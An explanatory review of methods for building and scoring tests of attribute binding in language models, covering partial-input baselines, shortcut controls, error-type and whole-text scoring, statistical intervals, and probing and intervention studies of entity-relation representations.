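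Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, deliberately built such a pattern by putting a code word in each of two sentences, so that the two words together revealed the answer but neither did alone. They also found a milder natural case in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding a single noun from the first sentence raised this to 74.6%.

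*Competency Problems* (2021) proposed that no single feature of a text should predict the answer. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that this isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. In its toy example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, yet a model can get a perfect score by memorising the four pairs.

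They also point out that balancing every combination of features would leave nothing to learn from. A generated binding test avoids this problem because its designer knows that the combination of name, relation and city should determine the answer, and can balance the rest.

### Running the partial solvers first

Before testing any model, the designer can program the partial solvers and run them on the finished items. The table compares Version B in its original wording and order with the new procedure, assuming both tests ask all nine questions. The last column gives the chance of getting all nine right.

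| Partial solver's answer | Original Version B | New procedure | All nine right, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last city in the text | 11% | 11% | Never |
| Last city in the person's sentence | 33% | 33% | Never |
| City in the relation's original place | 100% | 33% | 1 in 216 |
| City after the question's phrase, or else one of the person's cities | 100% | 33% | 1 in 216 |
| City with the right relation, random person | 33% | 33% | 1 in 216 |

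(The last two rows assume that a solver that has to guess uses each city once.)

These are expected scores, and the scores on a finished set of items can differ by chance or because of a programming mistake. The designer should therefore report what the solvers actually score alongside the model's results. With a similar check, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its tasks count as solved if the database stays unchanged.

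The best partial solver is also a fairer baseline than guessing. For example, on Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences of the form "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", a solver that links the food only to Bob can score 75%.

Hand-written solvers detect only the cues that the designer has thought of. To find others, in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a language model on the test itself. They hide the images of a visual test, train the model on the text and answers of four fifths of the questions, and score it on the remaining fifth. They repeat this until they have scored the model on every question. On two tests made from templates, the trained model scored 17.9 and 13.1 points higher than it had before training. One of the cues was that over half the answers to counting questions in one test were "2".

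For a binding test, the designer could delete the relation phrases and train a model on texts such as "Ben: Rome, Dakar, Quito." If the controls work, no solver's expected score on new texts can exceed 33%, so a score clearly above that means the designer missed a cue. All nine questions about a text have to stay in the same fifth of the data, or the model could learn eight answers and work out the ninth by elimination.

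Brown and colleagues also tried deleting the questions that were easiest to guess without the images. On one test, hand-written filters removed 54% of the questions and lowered a trained model's score without images from 44.7 to 32.0. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the remaining test measured a different mixture of skills. With a generated test, the designer can correct the program and produce new items instead of deleting questions, then run the solvers again to check whether the correction has added a cue.

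A high score for a partial solver doesn't prove that models use the shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models given the full text mostly succeeded on examples altered so that part of the text was no longer enough to find the answer. A low score for such a solver doesn't prove that a test has no shortcuts, either. *TRACTA* (2026), a generated benchmark, replaces identifiers that would otherwise stay the same across texts, and warns that removing this cue doesn't rule out others.

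### Scoring by error type

Of the eight wrong cities for each question, two are same-entity errors, two are same-relation errors and four are wrong in both respects. A model that picked its wrong answers at random would therefore make these errors in the proportions 25%, 25% and 50%.

A model finds the right person whenever its answer is correct or a same-entity error, and the right relation whenever its answer is correct or a same-relation error. Adding up these shares gives two further scores. Here are three imaginary models that all score 60%:

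| Model | Correct | Same-entity errors | Same-relation errors | Wrong in both | Right person | Right relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 36% | 2% | 2% | 96% | 62% |
| 2 | 60% | 2% | 36% | 2% | 62% | 96% |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 70% |

Model 1 nearly always gets the person right but often confuses birthplace, home and workplace. Model 2 often confuses the people but nearly always gets the relation right. Model 3's errors look like random choices among the other eight cities, as if its answer sometimes depended on neither the person nor the relation. Scores for the person and the relation should be compared with 33%, because a random choice from the table gets each of them right a third of the time. Refusals and cities that aren't in the text need a separate category.

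*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) applies a similar division to AI agents that do office tasks. No model chose the wrong tool, but every model family sometimes used the right tool on the wrong thing, for instance by emailing the wrong Alex. A single failure rate would not have distinguished these two kinds of error.

Accuracy also needs to be broken down by the answer's position in the sentence. A solver that always gives the last city in the person's sentence answers Perth for Cleo, Lima for Ana and Quito for Ben. In the example text, it gets one question right for each person and one for each relation, the same as the average result of guessing at random among each person's cities. Only the breakdown by position reveals the rule, because accuracy is 100% when the correct city comes last and 0% when it doesn't.

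Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this problem in tests of models' values. The tests label two options A and B and swap the labels half the time, so a model that always answers B appears perfectly neutral. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter under both arrangements on 61% of the dilemmas when accessed through a subscription tool, and on 22% with reasoning enabled. Won and colleagues recommend reporting this rate with every score. A binding test could likewise report how often a model answers from the same position.

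### Scoring whole texts

Suppose a solver identifies each person's three cities but assigns them to the three relations at random. Three cities can be assigned to three relations in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. Dakar is Ben's home in two of them, so the solver gets the question about Ben's home right one time in three. The same holds for the other eight questions, so its average score is 33%.

Only one of the six arrangements of Ben's cities is correct. The solver arranges each person's cities independently, so it gets the whole text right with probability 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 216. If it guessed afresh for every question, it could give Dakar twice, and its chance would fall to (1/3)⁹, or 1 in 19,683.

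Scoring by whole text therefore makes it much harder to pass by guessing. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) lowered the average guessing score on its visual tests from 22.47% to 2.89% with this and similar changes. The scorer must leave the model's answers unchanged, however. If it forced the three answers about Ben into the most likely one-to-one arrangement, a guesser's chance of getting them all right would rise from 1/27 to 1/6. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) derives the corresponding difference for matching images with captions.

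A whole-text score is only meaningful alongside the score per question. With nine questions per text, a model that gets 90% of the questions right could have as few as 10% of its texts fully right, if it never makes more than one error in a text, or as many as 90%, if it gets all nine questions wrong in the remaining texts. If its errors were independent, it would get 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the texts fully right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) develops this comparison for groups of related questions.

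An all-or-nothing score can also combine different kinds of failure. Winoground, an image-text test, pairs two images with two captions and counts a group as right only if the model prefers the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) found that about 60% of failures to choose the right image occurred because one image scored higher overall, even though the model still scored the correct pairing of both images above the swapped one. Removing this offset raised one CLIP model's group score from 9% to 31% without changing any of its caption choices. A language model might similarly favour one city whatever the question, so a test should report the types of error alongside the whole-text score.

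### Matched pairs

Two texts that use the same words but differ in one binding test that binding directly. To test the relation, the program can exchange two phrases and leave the cities in place:

- "Ben works in Rome, lives in Dakar and was born in Quito."
- "Ben works in Rome, was born in Dakar and lives in Quito."

Ben's home changes from Dakar to Quito. A solver that uses only the name, the cities and their order gives the same answer both times, so it can't get both right. Swapping the cities instead would be a weaker test, because a solver could get both right with the rule "take the second city after the name".

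The program can swap Ben's home with Cleo's to test whether a solver links each home to the right person. The same three cities still follow "lives in", so a solver that ignores the names should give the same answer as before.

The model should get credit only if it answers correctly for both texts in a pair. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls this contrast consistency and defines it for sets of any size whose items differ slightly. A solver that picks one of Ben's cities at random for each text passes one pair in nine on average. The pairs can also be used in interchange interventions.

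### New words and new templates

If a prompt includes worked examples, or if the experimenter trains a probe or a small model, the test should use different cities and relation phrases from those in the examples or training data. Kim and Schuster also used different layouts for training and testing. They gave each of their box texts a signature recording how many objects each box held at the start, such as 2111111, and made sure that no starting description in the test differed from a training one only in its object names.

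In Version B, the corresponding feature is the order of the facts. The facts about each of the three people can appear in six orders, which gives 216 layouts, enough to use some for training and others for testing. New cities and new phrases should appear both separately and together, because a method can keep working after either change alone but fail after both. In *Legible Failures*, a trained error detector kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models after any one of three changes, including new words, but lost it on one model after two changes at once.

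Published items can also end up in training data. A generator helps because the designer can keep some word lists private and make new items for each round of testing.

### How many texts are enough?

Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These methods need particular care in a binding test because the nine questions about a text aren't independent. A model that misreads the text may get several of them wrong.

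Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which take this into account. If every text has q questions and the correlation between two results from the same text is ρ, then approximately

clustered standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (q − 1)ρ).

If a model scores 80% on 200 texts with nine questions each, treating the 1,800 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±1.8 points. If the correlation between answers about the same text (ρ) is 0.25, the correct interval is about ±3.2 points. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. A matched pair should count as a single cluster, because its two texts are almost the same.

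Two models should answer the same items, so that the analyst can compare them question by question. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, a comparison on the 200 texts would detect a true difference of about 4.6 points 80% of the time. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals and comparisons from a table of results for each item.

The usual confidence intervals, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), are too narrow for small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson intervals, which work better for scores near 0% and 100%, or Bayesian methods, which can also handle questions grouped by text.

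The Wilson interval suits whole-text scores because each text contributes only one result. If a model gets none of 50 texts fully right, the ordinary interval has no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%. Even a few successes can be informative, because a solver that arranged each person's cities at random would get four or more of 200 texts fully right only about 1.5% of the time.

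Official guidance covers how to run tests more than how to write them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to measure the parts of a skill separately and to check whether a test has enough items, but it explicitly excludes how to build new tests.

### Controls that conflict

A shared vocabulary makes natural texts harder to write, since people rarely live in Lima and work in Cairo. Rare or invented words can make them odder still. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which puts rarer words into pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, acknowledges that oddity, implausibility and accidental ambiguity may affect its results.

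Questions whose answer is a person need texts in which cities recur, but recurring cities make errors hard to classify when the answer is a city. If Quito is both Ben's birthplace and Cleo's home, answering "Quito" when asked where Ben lives could be a same-entity error or a same-relation error. The two kinds of question therefore need separate texts.

Holding out words for testing quickly shrinks the vocabulary that remains. Reserving half of Dai and colleagues' 20 single-token cities leaves ten, and each text would use nine of them, so the texts would contain nearly all the same cities. Allowing city names of more than one token solves this, but the experimenter can then no longer compare all the answers at a single token.

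Balancing each text exactly can create a new pattern. In the example text, each relation comes first once, second once and third once. If the program guaranteed this in every text, a solver could work out the order of the third person's relations from the other two people's sentences. Shuffling each person's relations independently avoids this, but a small set of texts may then be unbalanced by chance. The designer can generate more texts, or choose a set that is balanced overall without balancing each text.

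## How well do models bind several attributes when shortcuts are removed?

Two studies from 2026 remove several of these shortcuts at once. Bogdan and Lindsey ask questions that models can answer only by using both the person and the relation. Dai and colleagues look inside two models for a record of which person and which relation each attribute belongs to.

### Two people, two verbs and two objects

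A typical text in Bogdan and Lindsey's test is "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares". The text contains four facts:

| Entity | prepares | consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | food | drinks |
| Bob | drinks | food |

Each object occurs once in every row and once in every column. A solver that uses only the name finds both objects in Alice's row, and one that uses only the verb finds both in the "prepares" column, so each scores 50%, the same as guessing. Word type doesn't help, because people can prepare or consume either object.

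The single word "food" is part of two facts, since Alice prepares it and Bob consumes it. Linguists call this construction right-node raising. *The Semantics of Resource Sharing in Lexical-Functional Grammar* treats NAFTA as the object of both verbs in "Bill supported, and Hillary opposed, NAFTA". Bogdan and Lindsey chose the construction because they expected it to push a model towards storing two bindings on one token.

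They wrote 100 such texts and asked all four questions about each, for a total of 400 prompts. Two comparison conditions give the same facts in other forms. The separated condition states each fact in its own sentence, beginning "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." The flipped condition puts the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The word "food" still occurs only once, but the model can now record one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

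Models had to answer at once, without written reasoning:

| Models | Result when two people share an object word |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Barely above chance |
| Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Llama-3.3-70B | Frequent errors |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Frequent errors |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | Most consistent success |

Most models were nearly perfect in the separated condition, and models did much better in the flipped condition than on the original sentences, so they could handle the vocabulary and the form of the question. Within each family, the more capable model did better. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

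The scores leave out answers that named neither object, which made up to 21% of a model's answers. A model with 90% accuracy on the remaining 79% would have answered only 71% of all prompts correctly.

### How half the facts can earn 50%, 75% or 100%

Bogdan and Lindsey warn that a score of up to 75% is not evidence of success. Suppose a model links each object only to the nearest person and verb. It represents that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks, but not who prepares what. If it answers both "consumes" questions correctly and guesses on the "prepares" questions, getting half of them right, its average is (100% + 100% + 50% + 50%)/4, or 75%.

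Instead of guessing the missing facts, the model might answer with whatever it has linked to the person in the question. Asked what Alice prepares, it would wrongly say "drinks", and it would make the same mistake about Bob. Or it might infer that since Alice consumes drinks, she must prepare the other thing.

| What the model does without a stored fact | "Consumes" questions | "Prepares" questions | Average |
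|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the person's other object | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Rules out the person's other object | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Models that score 50% and 100% could therefore both have stored only half the facts correctly. A solver that knows how the texts work needs just one fact. If it knows that Alice prepares food, it can infer that she consumes drinks and that Bob prepares drinks and consumes food. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can answer these questions, but their success doesn't show that they store two bindings on one token.

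Separate scores for the four questions would distinguish the first two rows of the table from uniform guessing or uniform competence. Bogdan and Lindsey give these scores in an appendix, and one question was consistently harder than the others. The type of error cannot distinguish these cases. If the model answers "drinks" when asked what Alice prepares, it has named both what Alice consumes and what Bob prepares, so the mistake is both a same-entity error and a same-relation error.

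### A second copy of the previous character

Bogdan and Lindsey first asked how much information a single token can hold. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each character's description implies one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations at the full stop of every sentence and trained a probe on these activations to identify the trait of each character described so far.

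An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights, so it works best if a model represents a trait in the same way everywhere. Their probe has several sets, called slots, and learns which ones to use. For character e and activations h, it predicts

p = softmax(Σₖ αₖ Wₖᵀh), with α = softmax(Rₑᵀh).

Here Wₖ contains the weights of slot k, and Rₑ determines how much the probe relies on each slot for character e.

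During training, one slot specialised in the character being described and another in the previous character. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. Average accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four.

The first two figures are close to what we would expect from these roles. The eight characters give 144 combinations of a full stop and a character to identify, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that always identified the current character's trait and guessed the rest would score about 27%. One that also always identified the previous character's trait would score about 46%.

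The weights of the two slots have a correlation of only 0.11, so while the model processes the text about Bob, Alice's trait is available in a different form from Bob's. This makes the model less likely to confuse the two.

Interchange interventions showed that, in a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the model used this second copy of Alice, at Bob's tokens, to answer "Who came after Alice?" Replacing the copy with activations from a list where Alice was in another place shifted the answer towards the character who followed her in that list. The same intervention had virtually no effect when the question was whether anyone was tall, or who the tall character was. For those questions, the model used the activations at Alice's own tokens.

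Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that this restriction may explain the errors on shared objects, since a model needs both facts from "food" to answer every question directly. They have not established the connection. Their interventions used separate sentences and one model, Qwen3-32B, and they did not examine the internals of the models that succeeded.

### Decodable information that goes unused

Other studies have found the same gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. On average across 14 models, a probe in *Legible Failures* recovered the right task on 32% of the questions that the model had answered wrongly, compared with a baseline of 12.5%.

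The study then shifted each model's activations away from the answer it had given and towards the one the probe had found, without using the answer key. Accuracy rose on all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, so some of the unused information could have changed the answer. But even shifting towards the correct answer repaired only 18% of errors in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, compared with every error in some other models, which shows that the place where a probe can read a binding doesn't always control the answer.

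Dai and colleagues give another example from the test about a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada. When a text went against gender stereotypes, Tulu-2-13B answered direct questions correctly only about 56% of the time. Their probe of the model's activations at the word "male" or "female" identified the right person 94% of the time.

The gap between what can be decoded from a model and what affects its output also appears outside binding. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions in Qwen3-14B that often revealed a concept's parent category but had only weak control over the model's predictions. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), probes recovered geometric relations that a model's answers did not reflect. Correcting for the model's preference for certain answer words narrowed the gap but did not close it.

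*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an established way to check whether a model uses what a probe finds, which is to remove the directions the probe found and measure how much the model's performance changes. Dai and colleagues use a related approach.

### A grid of entities and relations

Each text had three entities, four relations and attributes drawn from a single word list. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts as short stories, 1,000 for each of five subjects, such as cities and jobs.

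Dai and colleagues number the entities and, separately, the relations in the order the text introduces them. Each attribute then has two numbers. In Version B, Dakar is (2, 2), because Ben is the second person and "lives in" is the second relation.

They recorded the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at each attribute, mainly in layer 15, and used partial least squares regression to test whether the activations contained the two numbers. This method finds a few directions in the activations that vary as closely as possible with the numbers. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

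Two to five of the 4,096 directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. On a plot of the two main directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. This extends retrieval by position, one of the three mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues identify, from one dimension to two.

The regression worked almost as well when Dai and colleagues replaced the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 3, 9, 27, so the activations seem to preserve the order of the cells but not any particular spacing.

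### Moving an answer to another cell

For Version B, one of the analogy questions might be "Ana is to Oslo as Ben is to what?" Oslo is Ana's birthplace, so the answer is Ben's birthplace, Quito.

If the model uses the grid, it should get the relation from "Oslo" and the person from "Ben", and then retrieve the city in the cell where they meet. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing one index at a time:

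1. They averaged the difference, within the grid, between activations for relation 1 and activations for relation 2.
2. They added this difference to the activations at the example city in the question, here "Oslo".
3. They checked whether the score of the original answer (Quito) fell and the score of the answer one column over (Dakar) rose.

The scores changed as predicted in all five subjects and both models. Changing the entity index at "Ben" favoured the next person's city, and changing either index at the last word of the question also had the predicted effect. In a separate experiment, disturbing the attributes' activations along the grid greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

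These results show that the models use the grid, at least for questions of this form. They tell us less about how strongly the grid determines the answer, because the main measure is a change in two scores rather than the share of answers that switched. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, which did count answers, found that edits between eating and carrying almost never worked in a Llama model, so the evidence that such edits can switch the relation in Llama is mixed.

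### Does the relation index escape the order shortcut?

In the ordinary texts, everyone's facts appear in the same order, so a regression could fit perfectly by recovering only a city's position after the name.

Dai and colleagues tried to separate the two by altering the texts. In the shuffled texts, the first person's facts keep their order, which fixes the relation numbers, while the facts about the other two people change places. In the ablated texts, some of the facts about those two people are missing. R² was about 0.8 both when the regression was trained on altered texts and tested on ordinary ones, and when it was trained on ordinary texts and tested on altered ones.

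They also wrote texts in 13 patterns that leave out different facts. In pattern 5, for example, the first person has relations 1 and 2, the second has 1 and 3, and the third has 2 and 4. Across the patterns, R² was about 0.95.

For comparison, the table gives the R² we would expect from a partial solver. Its index contains the person's number and the city's place among that person's facts, but nothing about the relation. The calculation assumes that the shuffles are random and that the score is a plain average of the fits for entity and relation.

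| Regression learns from | Tested on | Index that only counts places | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts | Shuffled texts | 0.33 | about 0.8 |
| Shuffled texts | Ordinary texts | 0.78 | about 0.8 |
| Pattern 5 | Pattern 5 | 0.97 | about 0.95 |
| Pattern 6 | Pattern 6 | 0.77 | about 0.95 |

The 0.33 in the first row is the average of a perfect fit of 1 for entity and a fit of −0.33 for relation. Two of the three people have their facts in random order. For those two, the average squared difference between a city's place and its relation number is 2.5, so the average over the whole text is 1.67. The numbers 1 to 4 have a variance of 1.25, so the fit for relation is 1 − 1.67/1.25, or −0.33.

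The observed 0.8 is well above that, so the relation index is not just a count. But an index halfway between the relation's number and the city's place would score 0.83, so order could still contribute a lot. The opposite direction, from shuffled to ordinary texts, is hardly informative, because pure counting would do about as well as the models' activations did.

Pattern 5 doesn't rule out counting either, because each person's remaining facts are still in ascending order, so an earlier place usually means a lower relation number. Pattern 6 is a better test because its second person has only relations 3 and 4. But the third city in the text always has relation 3, so a regression could still learn the relation from a city's place in the whole text. That shortcut is harder to use when the regression learns from one pattern and is tested on another. Dai and colleagues found that the indices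 transferred well between patterns, except to or from the simplest ones, where each relation occurs only once.

Their strongest evidence against counting comes from relations with similar meanings. In one set of job texts, the first three relations are alike ("works as", "serves as" and "takes on the role of") and the fourth is a dislike. In a second set, the first relation is a current job and the other three are all negative. If the grid encoded only a relation's position in the text, the third job would resemble the same neighbours in both sets. Instead, its representation was close to those of the first two jobs in the first set and to that of the fourth in the second. The grid therefore reflects what a relation means as well as where it appears in the text.

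The interventions also kept working on the shuffled texts. A cleaner test would shuffle each person's facts independently, including the first person's, and give each relation a fixed number regardless of where it appears. "Was born in" would then be relation 1 even in a text that mentions birthplaces last.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic texts and don't explain how a model builds the grid. They studied the main mechanism in only two models, each with 8 billion parameters. In a dataset of real documents, the indices were easier to recover from passages that resembled those used to fit the regression.

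### The same object in two contexts

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies a similar structure, with a context in place of the relation. One text reads "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Both contexts draw from the same four colours, and the two statements come in random order, so neither the colour word nor its position reveals the context.

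When two objects each had two colours, Qwen2.5-3B retrieved the right colour 85% of the time and Pythia-2.8B 45% of the time. A solver that used only the object, or only the context, would score 50%, so Qwen was combining object and context much of the time. Pythia's score is no evidence that it could do so.

Steele and colleagues then searched for directions that control which context the model reads from. In Qwen, replacing the activations along one learned direction switched the answer in 88% of cases, compared with 58% for a random direction. Using four learned directions switched it in every case.

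In another experiment, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Directions that always changed the colour Qwen reported never changed the person it chose. Whether a model uses a piece of information can therefore depend on the task, as it did with the copy of Alice at Bob's tokens.

Steele and colleagues also found that the object and the context combined almost additively. In three small models, the sum of an object term and a context term explained 92% to 95% of the variation.

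### Why a model with a grid can still fail

Addition works well when each attribute word belongs to one cell, as in the texts of Dai and colleagues. It fails on Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences. Suppose a model marks an object by adding up the people and verbs that go with it:

- food = (Alice + prepares) + (Bob + consumes)
- drinks = (Bob + prepares) + (Alice + consumes)

The two sums are identical, so the model can't use them to identify which object Alice prepares. On the grid, both objects would be at the same point in the middle of the four cells. In the separated condition, "food" occurs twice, and each occurrence can have its own cell.

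This would explain how a model can represent relations and still score near chance on these sentences, but none of the three studies tests it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest several ways stronger models might avoid the problem. A model could have one combined marker for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", or it could put the second fact on the next token.

Another, simpler explanation is that a model may read "Alice prepares" as a complete clause, meaning that she gets ready, and so never link her to the food. The comparison sentences don't allow that reading, so they can't rule out this explanation.

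A text with four people would help separate the two explanations: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Cleo prepares and Dan consumes drinks." The sums now differ, so a model that adds up markers should be able to say what Alice prepares, while a model that never linked Alice to the food should still have trouble. A model could answer these questions from the name alone, which is acceptable here because the test is meant to find the cause of an error, not to measure binding.

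### Shortcuts that remain

The designs of Bogdan and Lindsey and of Dai and colleagues have different gaps:

| Cue | Bogdan and Lindsey | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Word type | Removed | Removed |
| Order | The nearest person and verb give half the answers | Available in ordinary texts, reduced in shuffled ones |
| Repeated wording | Questions repeat the verb | Analogy questions remove the relation phrase |
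| Elimination | One fact determines the other three | Twelve different attributes prevent it |

The repeated verb leaves a substantial shortcut. "Alice prepares" occurs only once in the text, and the next object after it is the right answer. A solver that found this phrase and chose the next object would score 100%.

A shortcut could have helped the best two models succeed, but it can't explain the errors that many models made, so those errors are more informative. The central result of Dai and colleagues is a representation, not a test score, so the fixed order mainly affects what the relation index means.

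### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. No published results on the shared-object sentences appear to exist for models released in 2026. The errors of Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o are a poor guide to what current models can do, especially because the stronger model in each family did better.

Ravulapalli and Chadha show that results can depend heavily on the choice of models, even for simple pairs. They measured the number of pairs at which a model's recall fell past the halfway point. In a wider set of models, the median was 3 for 17 models with training methods from before 2023, and 16 for 12 more recent ones. Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 24, the most the test could measure. But the groups overlap, and OPT-6.7B, one of the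 older models, also reached 24.

Written reasoning also changes the task. Bogdan and Lindsey note that a reasoning model often rewrites "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" as two sentences, one for each person. Most of the models they tested were already nearly perfect on this separated version.

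## Can the controls make a test understate competence?

A model can bind correctly and still fail a binding test. Controls make this more likely because invented words are unfamiliar, longer texts require more searching, listing objects exactly gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and analogies require an extra inference.

Developmental psychologists have the same problem with children, who may fail a task because they don't understand the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use the term task demands for challenges unrelated to the ability the researcher wants to measure. They distinguish these from difficulty, which increases when an arithmetic test uses larger numbers. Turning the sums into word problems changes the test's demands. In a binding test, adding people to the text increases the difficulty, and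 requiring an unfamiliar answer format adds a demand.

Hu and Frank compared high- and low-demand versions of four tasks, using 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the grammar task, they either asked a model which of two sentences was better or checked which one it gave the higher probability. Models generally did better on the second measure. The gap tended to shrink as models grew, though it was fairly flat in the Pythia and OLMo families. In two other tasks, they compared having a model write an answer with having it choose from a set. Guessing may explain part of that gap, because a model that can't do the task can still pick the right option by chance but will rarely write it. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because both versions have two options.

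*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) calls the assumption that failing a test always means lacking the ability "auxiliary oversight". According to the paper, a model that has the ability may still fail because of task demands, because it has too little computation (for example, when it has to answer without written reasoning), or because one process inside it interferes with another. Interference is the hardest of these to excuse in a binding test, because retrieval is part of what the test measures. A model that still holds Ben's current city but answers with his old one has failed to retrieve the right attribute.

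### Tracking objects in short stories

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue that the boxes task is more like solving a puzzle or running a program than reading, and that low scores on it may therefore reflect the demands of the task rather than the limits of the models.

Their own test uses short stories about somebody tidying a room. A program fills templates from lists of six names, 12 objects and four containers (bag, basket, box and drawer), and the question is where one object ends up. At level 1, one object goes into one container, and at level 2 it then moves to another. Level 3 has two objects, level 4 has three and level 5 has four. In one level 3 story, Sophia puts a key in the basket and notices a photo there. She moves the key to the box, then the photo to the bag.

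The explicit version asks for the name of the container. In the implicit version, people choose between answers, but models get no question. Instead, Drożdż and Heilbron compare the probabilities a model gives to two continuations, one where the character later takes the object from the right container and one where the character takes it from a wrong one.

Forty-eight native English speakers did levels 1 to 4, with up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. The analysis of each version excluded anyone who scored below 50% on it, leaving 41 people for the explicit version and 43 for the implicit one. The models' totals below also include level 5.

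| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| People, all levels | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| People, level 1 | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| People, level 4 | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia 70M | Not analysed | 53.5% |
| Pythia 12B | Not analysed | 89.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B, instruction-tuned | 55.3% | 78.0% |

Pythia's implicit score rose with every increase in size, and Drożdż and Heilbron report that it reached human level at 410 million parameters. Two larger models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were nearly perfect at every level.

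Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised OLMo 2's explicit scores by up to 52.4 points but did not improve its implicit scores. The 1B model's implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that the untuned models could already track the objects and that tuning mainly helped them express the answer.

They also checked whether models relied on likely pairings, such as keys in boxes. Some stories replaced the objects with invented words ("pothlard" for "postcard"), and others used improbable objects such as a volcano or happiness. The models assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the ordinary ones, yet accuracy stayed within three points in every condition. This is encouraging for the use of invented words as a control, although only the objects had invented names and the possible answers were still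 ordinary words.

### The case for code

Earlier results had suggested that models need far more than 410 million parameters. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, used the boxes task to compare models with and without extra training on code. The code training clearly helped Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B. It helped Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B only slightly, and neither version of Llama 2 7B beat the random baseline once an operation had affected the box. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit.

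The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama 70B, scored 64.9% on boxes affected by at least one operation. The proposed explanation is that writing correct code requires keeping track of variables, which gives a model practice in tracking states.

Drożdż and Heilbron reply that training on code may help models with the program-like form of the boxes task and not with tracking itself. They acknowledge that their results can't settle this, because Pythia and OLMo 2 were also trained on code.

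Answer format explains little of the low scores on the boxes task. Kim and colleagues forced every answer into the required pattern, so a model couldn't lose points for bad formatting. Kim and Schuster had also checked whether listing all seven boxes at once lowered GPT's scores, and found that it did worse when asked for one box at a time.

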